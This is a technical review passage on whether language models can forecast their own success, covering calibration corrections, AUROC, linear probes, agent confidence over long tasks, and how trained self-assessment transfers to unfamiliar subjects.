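In the example with 200 tasks, the model solved 80 of the 120 tasks with a forecast of 95%, and 20 of the 80 tasks with a forecast of 80%. A correction can replace 95% with 67% and 80% with 25%, which makes the forecasts calibrated. A model that took contracts with a forecast above 50% would now make $0.20 on each instead of nothing. But the AUROC is still 0.70, because the correction preserves the order of the forecasts as long as a is positive, and tasks with equal forecasts still have equal forecasts. No formula that uses only the forecast can separate the 80 tasks at 95% that the model solved from the 40 it failed.

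If the original ranking is poor, the corrected forecasts can't vary much. With an AUROC of 0.58, GPT's corrected forecasts are probably close to 35% for most tasks. That is a reasonable estimate of the average, but it hardly helps anyone decide which patches to check.

Improving the ranking requires new information about individual tasks. The instruction to look for bugs lowered GPT's forecasts by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so it mostly lowered the average forecast. It lowered Gemini's forecasts by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16. Those larger drops on failures would improve the ranking, but neither difference was statistically significant.

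The correction also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose the model is tested on a new set of tasks and can solve only 20% of them, but its forecasts for solvable and unsolvable tasks follow the same pattern as before. The corrected forecasts would average 45%, more than twice the true success rate.

### When the tasks get harder

That calculation assumes that harder tasks affect the model's forecasts only through the mix. In practice, a model may recognise from the description that a task is harder. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) comes closest to testing this directly, by comparing forecasts on two benchmarks. In both, a model does practical jobs, such as configuring a server, by typing commands into a terminal. TBLite has 100 tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89, which are harder on average. The table gives approximate forecasts for three models, derived from the published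 success rates and overconfidence. GLM-5.2 is a large open-weight model, and the other two are small enough to run on a consumer device.

| Model | Success rate, TBLite → Terminal-Bench | Average forecast | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% → 62% | 86% → 77% | 13 → 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% → 32% | 77% → 56% | 22 → 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% → 22% | 80% → 63% | 38 → 41 |

All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder benchmark, by 80% to 90% of the drop in their success rates. Subtracting each model's overconfidence on TBLite from its average forecast on Terminal-Bench would have given an estimate only 2 to 3 points too high. This is the same calculation as the difference of confidences for image classifiers.

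With so few tasks, an increase of 2 or 3 points in overconfidence could easily be due to chance. The two benchmarks also contain similar kinds of work, so the result may not hold for a larger shift, such as from terminal tasks to legal research.

The forecasts were much less reliable for single tasks. On one Terminal-Bench task, both GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32. Suvarna and colleagues report Brier scores, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome (lower is better). On TBLite these were 0.21 for GLM-5.2 and between 0.30 and 0.40 for the small models. Forecasting each model's average success rate for every task would have scored better for all three models, about 0.20 for GLM-5.2 and 0.25 for the small models, but it requires knowing that rate.

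### Long searches and household tasks

Some agents work through dozens of steps, and an early warning of failure could save most of them. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models as agents on three sets of difficult questions that could be researched on the web, and had the agents state their confidence at every step. Confidence stated at the end had an average AUROC of 0.85, better than measures based on the probabilities of the model's words. Halfway through, no measure exceeded 0.60, and 90% of the way through, none reached 0.70. Combining five measures in one classifier did not help.

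Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, one of the three sets, 87% of attempts included at least one change, and the average was 8.5. One agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence started at 70% and fell to 55% over four searches as it tried different clues. The fourth search combined two of the clues and led it to the right person, and its final confidence was 95%. The early figures described searches that it later abandoned. Confidence became more informative after the last change of direction, but nobody knows while an agent is working whether it will change direction again. Li and colleagues found it more effective to let the agent finish and restart it if its final confidence was low.

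The final AUROC of 0.85 is far higher than the 0.51 to 0.58 for finished software patches. This may be because an agent can check a possible answer against every clue in the question, whereas a patch has to pass tests that the agent can't see. If so, a good result on one kind of work is weak evidence of how well stated confidence will predict success on another.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent multimodal models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 tasks in a simulated home. The tasks ranged from waving to multi-step chores such as cleaning a stain and then sitting down. In about half the attempts, the simulator interfered, for example by making the agent drop an object. Before starting, each model listed the requirements it expected to meet and said how confident it was that the whole list was right.

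The models generally expected near-complete success. They lowered their forecasts as they worked, but the final ones were usually still too high, even when the task was over, partly because the models mistook other events for progress. When the simulator made an agent drop a piece of bread, a model concluded from the agent's empty hand that it had eaten the bread, although the bread was visible on the floor. Such mistakes raised the models' confidence in their forecasts.

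Confidence before the task had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.87, which is better than in the software studies. The wide range of difficulty probably helped, because waving and a long chore are easier to rank by difficulty than two software faults. An AUROC therefore depends on the mix of tasks, and can fall when an agent moves to tasks of more similar difficulty. Yang and colleagues also recalibrated the confidence scores using outcomes from other tasks in the same test set. This reduced the calibration error for every model, but they did not test the correction on a different set of tasks.

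### Do the newest models underestimate themselves?

Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, found the opposite error. Recent models guessed too low when asked to estimate their own score on the Epoch Capability Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, and the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores. The models barely changed their estimates when they could browse the web and write code to test their abilities. When they did change them, it was mostly because they found out when their training data ended and inferred that they must be a newer model.

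Variengien calls these "quick experimental results", so they are weaker evidence than the larger studies. They also test whether a model can estimate its index, which is different from judging whether it can do a particular task. To estimate an index, a model has to know how the scale works and where current models fall on it, and its training data mostly describe older models. A model can easily place itself too low on the scale and still be too confident that it can fix a particular fault. Haiku 5.5 seems to have done something like this, since it was also one of the overconfident models in the simulated home.

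Barkan and colleagues found that overconfidence fell across the Claude models, so models might become underconfident on single tasks too. But the November 2026 results from the simulated home show that this had not generally happened. A fixed rule such as "subtract 20 points" is therefore risky, because both the size and the direction of the error depend on the model and the question.

### Forecasts for a whole task

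A hospital considering a language model for a new prediction problem may care more about how well the model performs overall than about single cases. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 31 tables of data from fields such as medicine and finance. Four models estimated the probability of an outcome, such as having diabetes, from a person's details, without any labelled examples. The researchers again used AUROC to measure how well these probabilities ranked the people in each table.

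The researchers first described each task to each model and asked it to rate its own skill or forecast its AUROC. These ratings were almost unrelated to performance for the three weaker models, and only moderately related for GPT-4o, the strongest. The standard deviation of a model's probabilities on unlabelled records was a better predictor. Across the 31 tables, its R² with AUROC was 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.27 for Llama 3.1 8B, the highest of any measure for both models.

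The spread is informative because models often fail by giving everyone nearly the same answer. If a model gives every patient a 30% risk, the spread is zero and the AUROC is 0.5. But a large spread doesn't guarantee success. A model that gave 5% to a random half of the patients and 95% to the rest would have a spread of 0.45 and an AUROC of 0.5. Ren and colleagues found outliers of this sort, but the spread is still useful for screening. They added 285 tasks by asking the models to predict other columns of the same tables, and the tasks on which GPT-4o mini had a spread of at least 0.4 had an average AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for all tasks.

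Good performance on one column was a poor guide to performance on another column of the same table. For GPT-4o mini, only 19% of the variation in AUROC was between tables, and the rest was between columns within a table. So a user who checks a model on columns with known answers can't assume it will do well on the missing one, even for the same people.

Someone deciding whether to build a benchmark may not yet have even unlabelled data. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can forecast a benchmark score from a written description alone. The researchers collected 2,290 results from published papers and removed the scores and the dataset names. The forecasting model then estimated each score on a scale from 0 to 100. All the results came from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so the best forecaster, GPT-5, was predicting older models' performance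 rather than its own.

For results collected from 2025 papers, GPT-5's forecasts were off by 14.8 points on average, while guessing the average score every time would have been off by 23.0. Some of this advantage could come from having seen the results in training, so Park and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on 79 results from newly released papers before search engines had indexed them. With web search, its average error was 14.1 points, compared with 25.5 for guessing the average. The 23 forecasts in which GPT-5 stated more than 50% confidence had an average error of 9.3 points.

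The forecasts were more useful for comparing parts of the same benchmark. GPT-5 correctly predicted which of two parts would have the higher score much more often than chance, particularly when the real gap was large. Seven PhD students who forecast scores from the same descriptions had an average error of 19.6 points, larger than GPT-5's on the same items, but the sample was small.

In about a third of the 100 largest errors, GPT-5 predicted a score too close to what random guessing would give. In another third, it underestimated how mistakes accumulate over several steps. For example, a model that gets each of five necessary steps right 90% of the time gets all five right only 59% of the time if the mistakes are independent.

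Forecasts from a description have an average error of 14 or 15 points. Running the model on ten randomly chosen questions and marking the answers would estimate its accuracy with an average error of about 12 points at most, so a forecast is mainly useful before anyone has written those questions.

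## Does learned self-assessment carry over to unfamiliar questions?

When people ask a language model how likely it is to succeed, its estimate is often too high. Developers can instead use the model's results on past questions to train it to forecast its own success. This usually works well on more questions of the same kind. But people ask models about many subjects, so a trained forecast is much more useful if it also works on subjects missing from the training data.

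### Training a model on its own record

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave Anthropic's models trivia questions and sampled 30 answers to each. If 20 of the 30 were right, the model's chance of success on that question was about 67%. They then trained the models to predict this chance from the question alone.

The table gives the AUROC of these predictions for the largest model (52 billion parameters). For the last column, the model was also trained on arithmetic, story completion and Python programming.

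| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on all four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python programming | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Neither training set included word problems, so both figures in the last row measure transfer. The rise from 0.62 to 0.75 suggests that training on varied tasks helps with a new task.

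Calibration transferred less well than ranking. After training on trivia only, the model had a Brier score of 0.19 on arithmetic, despite its excellent ranking there. On story completion it scored 0.43, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always forecasting 50%. It predicted a low chance of success on almost every story, including the many it could complete. Varied training did not fix calibration either, because it turned underconfidence on word problems into overconfidence.

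The model's predictions changed sensibly when the prompt included new information. It predicted an 18% chance of correctly naming the state whose rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. This rose to 78% when the prompt included an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the training had used only questions with no added text.

A model could also forecast its own accuracy well by recognising questions that are hard for any model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model gave itself a 46% to 48% chance of being right on the questions only it could answer, and a 41% chance on those only the other could. The forecasts therefore contained some information about the particular model, but not much.

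### Linear probes

Each layer of a network turns a question into a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of these numbers. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built one that predicts success before the model writes anything:

1. Average the activations over questions the model answers correctly, and separately over those it gets wrong.
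2. Subtract the second average from the first to get a direction, w.
3. Score a new question with activations h as (h − m) · w / ‖w‖, where m is the midpoint between the averages.

Suppose each list contains only two numbers, and the averages are (4, 1) for correct answers and (1, 5) for wrong ones. Then w is (3, −4) and m is (2.5, 3). A question with activations (5, 2) scores (2.5 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 2.3, which is positive, so the probe predicts success.

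They trained probes on trivia for six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained a classifier that uses only the question text, and asked each model for its confidence. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
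| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| School maths word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The text classifier did slightly better on trivia but worse on the other factual datasets, and on arithmetic it did worse than guessing. This suggests the activations contain information about what the model knows that the classifier could not get from the question's text.

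On mathematics, the probe did well on sums such as 5 plus 2 but performed close to chance on word problems. Training it on more trivia questions did not help. A probe trained on word problems did reasonably well on other word problems, so the activations contain some relevant information, but in a different direction from the one for trivia. One plausible reason is that a model either has or lacks the stored fact when it finishes reading a trivia question, whereas its success on a word problem depends on steps it has yet to take.

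The probe may also partly measure how familiar a name is. Among one model's answers about birth years, the highest-scoring correct ones included those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. But its answer for the writer A. A. Milne also scored highly, and it was wrong by ten years.

If success is hard to predict because of the steps still to come, longer reasoning should make it harder. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with three reasoning settings. The model's accuracy on three mathematics datasets rose from 87% at the shortest setting to 92% at the longest, while the AUROC of a linear probe predicting its success fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A non-linear probe still reached 0.76 at the longest setting.

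Those averages are noisy, because one of the datasets has only 30 problems and the model failed just two of them at the longest setting. In a larger test with 2,975 competition problems, the rank correlation between the linear probe's predictions and the actual success rates also fell, from 0.58 to 0.40, and the non-linear probe did even worse. On programming tasks, however, the linear probe's AUROC hardly changed. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained new probes for each setting and did not test whether a probe for mathematics works on programming, so their result concerns how strong the signal is, not whether it transfers.

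### Accuracy or consistency?

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what a model learns when people train it to predict its own accuracy. They used multiple-choice questions, so that they could calculate two quantities exactly from the probabilities a model gives to the options. Accuracy is the probability of the correct option. Consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are:

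consistency = 1 − (entropy of the probabilities) / log(number of options)

Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth.

| Model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra 97%, others 1% each | 97% | 88% |
| Sydney 97%, others 1% each | 1% | 88% |
| 25% each | 25% | 0% |

The second model almost always gives the same wrong answer. A forecast that tracks accuracy would be close to zero for this model, but one that tracks consistency would be as high as for the first model.

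Yax and colleagues trained ten small open-weight models on academic, medical or arithmetic questions. Each model learned to predict its original accuracy through a linear probe and small adjustments to the network. They then tested the models on whole topics kept out of the training data, such as philosophy, eye medicine and easy multiplication.

The correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy on the test topics rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. This suggests transfer, but on the academic and medical questions, the forecasts correlated more strongly with the consistency of the models' answers than with their accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation on medical questions was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Its forecasts never fell below 25%, the rate for random guessing, and were high for many questions on which it reliably chose the same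 wrong option. On arithmetic, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

Arithmetic might have differed only because its test topic was so similar to its training topics, which included easy addition and harder multiplication. To check this, the researchers tested every trained model on every dataset. The table shows the forecasts' correlation with accuracy minus their correlation with consistency, so a positive number means the forecasts correlated more strongly with accuracy.

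| Trained on | Tested on | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic and medical questions | −0.14 |
| Academic or medical questions | All datasets | −0.13 |

When models trained on arithmetic moved to other subjects, their forecasts tracked consistency more closely than accuracy. The same was true of models trained on other subjects and tested on arithmetic, so the result was not due to the arithmetic questions themselves. The differences are modest because accuracy and consistency usually go together, and they don't measure how good the forecasts were.

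The same pattern appeared for individual questions. Yax and colleagues used text embeddings to measure the distance from each of 38,581 test questions to the 100 most similar training questions. The greater the distance, the closer the forecast tended to be to consistency rather than accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance explains about a quarter of the variation.

Early in training, the models learned to track consistency. Later, their forecasts tracked accuracy almost perfectly on the academic and medical training questions, but still tracked consistency on the test topics. The models had apparently learned how well they did on particular questions and very similar ones.

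The forecasts might have tracked consistency only because the probe was at the end of the network, where the model has almost finished computing the answer probabilities. To test this, Yax and colleagues repeated the training with the probe halfway through the network. The forecasts' correlation with accuracy on the test topics fell from 0.73 to 0.55. They still tracked consistency on academic and medical questions. On arithmetic, the earlier forecasts had tracked accuracy much more closely than consistency, but the new ones no longer did.

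These experiments used small models that answered without reasoning, so the result may not hold for the strongest current models. But the explanation applies more broadly. A model can assign as much confidence to a false answer as to a true one, and its internal state may not differ between the two. Ensembles have the same weakness when their members agree on a wrong answer.

Consistency is still a useful signal, because it is available for any question and a good model's consistent answers are usually right. But the relation between consistency and accuracy can change between subjects, which is a concept shift for anyone who relies on consistency. Suppose a model is equally consistent on 100 geography questions and 100 questions about popular misconceptions, and forecasts a 90% chance of success on each question. If it gets 90 of the geography questions and 60 of the misconception questions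 right, its forecasts are calibrated for geography but 30 percentage points too high for misconceptions.

### Training on agreement

The agreement method mentioned earlier, from *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, deliberately uses consistency because measuring it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The model answers each training question twice, and a classifier learns to use the activations at the end of the first answer to predict whether the two answers agree. A second step adjusts the classifier's predictions to match the observed rates of agreement. After training, the model answers each new question only once.

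The table shows the average calibration error, in percentage points, after three kinds of shift. The last column gives consistency, measured directly as the share of 100 further answers that agree with the first.

| What changed | Model's token probabilities | Agreement method | 100 further answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of maths problems | 13.5 | 7.6 | 4.5 |
| Maths dataset | 10.1 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
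| Question-answering dataset | 29.0 | 15.7 | 14.1 |

On the question-answering datasets, the error arises mainly because consistent answers are often wrong. Measuring consistency almost exactly would have reduced the error by less than two points. On the new maths datasets, consistency was a good guide to correctness, but the classifier had trouble predicting it. Without a shift, the method's error on maths was 4.6 points. The method's mathematical guarantee covers agreement rather than correctness, and it no longer applies after a shift.

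### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence in words, by rewarding accurate forecasts. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, had models state their confidence twice, before reasoning and after answering. The reward for each statement was

1 − (confidence − target)²

The target for the first statement was the share of attempts at that problem that the model got right. The target for the second was 1 if this particular answer was right and 0 if not.

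Models with 7 and 30 billion parameters were trained on mathematics, then tested on trivia, difficult science questions (GPQA) and short factual questions (SimpleQA). The table gives results for the 7- and 30-billion-parameter models, in that order. These results measure confidence after answering, so they don't show how well confidence before answering transferred. The last column gives the Brier score of a forecaster who always states the model's true success rate on that dataset.

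| Test questions | Success rate | Calibration error (points) | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78% / 82% | 2.8 / 2.2 | 0.81 / 0.80 | 0.130 / 0.115 | 0.172 / 0.150 |
| Trivia | 63% / 57% | 8.2 / 11.1 | 0.81 / 0.86 | 0.173 / 0.170 | 0.233 / 0.245 |
| GPQA | 38% / 58% | 9.3 / 2.5 | 0.59 / 0.73 | 0.246 / 0.205 | 0.236 / 0.244 |
| SimpleQA | 5% / 5% | 29.6 / 39.9 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.163 / 0.214 | 0.048 / 0.047 |

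The training transferred well to trivia, where confidence ranked answers at least as well as on mathematics. On GPQA, the larger model did well, but the smaller one did slightly worse than the constant forecast.

On SimpleQA, both models were badly overconfident. They were right about 5% of the time, but their calibration errors imply an average confidence of roughly 35% and 45%. Training that rewarded only correct answers left much larger errors, of 79 and 94 points. For the larger model, a rival method that states confidence once had a calibration error of 37.4 points, slightly lower than CALIBER's, but its AUROC was also lower, at 0.60. Because the success rate was so low, these AUROC values depend on relatively few correct answers.

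Choosing the right targets mattered most on unfamiliar questions. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, the smaller model's calibration error on mathematics hardly changed. On the other three datasets, the error rose for both models, for example from 11 to 26 points for the larger model on trivia.

The best evidence here on whether a model can predict its own accuracy before reasoning comes from another rival method, which has the model state its confidence only at that point. Its AUROC with the larger model was 0.51 on mathematics and 0.50 on trivia, no better than guessing. These scores may reflect a training problem rather than a limit on what a model can predict in advance. With CALIBER, confidence before reasoning also tended to collapse to a few values until the researchers trained that estimate alone for the first 100 to 400 steps.

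### Agents that learn from outcomes

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) used a similar reward for an agent with 7 billion parameters. The agent stated its chance of success at every step, and the reward was based on comparing this estimate with the final outcome. The tasks came from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, where the agent succeeded in about 20% of attempts.

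Training with four versions of the reward raised the AUROC over the first three steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes differences in difficulty. The AUROC for this comparison did not clearly improve, going from 0.61 before training to between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards. The agent became better at recognising hard tasks, but not at recognising when an attempt was going badly.

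The calibration error over all steps also fell, from 42 points to between 5 and 12, but much of this drop came from the agent learning that success is rare. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Such an agent could be underconfident if it moved to easier tasks.

Position in the task is another shortcut. In a separate experiment with recorded attempts, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output had an AUROC of 0.79 on ALFWorld, compared with 0.68 for the trained confidence. The step number doesn't help compare attempts at the start, so counting steps can't explain the improvement over the first three steps.

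Hathidara describes a "transfer" to TextWorld, a set of text-based games, but retrained the agent on those games. The agent then got better at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task during the first few steps. This shows that the training method works in a second setting, but it doesn't show that what the agent learned in one setting carries over to another.

### Transfer or a shared shortcut?

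The studies changed different things, so their results are not directly comparable.

| Study | What changed between training and testing | Simpler signal that could explain success |
|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | Kind of task | General difficulty |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Topic, then kind of task | Familiar names |
| Yax and colleagues | Topic, then whole subject | Consistency |
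| *Binary Agreement* | Language or dataset | Consistency, by design |
| Finlay and colleagues | Subject, difficulty and question format | Consistency or general difficulty |
| Hathidara | New tasks in the same environment | Low success rate, task difficulty |

The strongest evidence of transfer comes from CALIBER on trivia and from the linear probes on factual questions, which did better than a classifier that saw the same questions. In both cases, the forecasts clearly helped with subjects outside the training data. But a model that tracked only its own consistency might have produced similar results.

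A stricter test would take questions from a new subject and keep only those the model answers consistently. Suppose the model gets 80 of 100 such questions right. Forecasts that track consistency would be nearly the same for all 100, with an AUROC close to 0.5, while forecasts that track accuracy would be lower for the 20 mistakes. The medical questions used by Yax and colleagues come closest to this test, and the forecasts stayed high for many of the model's most consistent mistakes.
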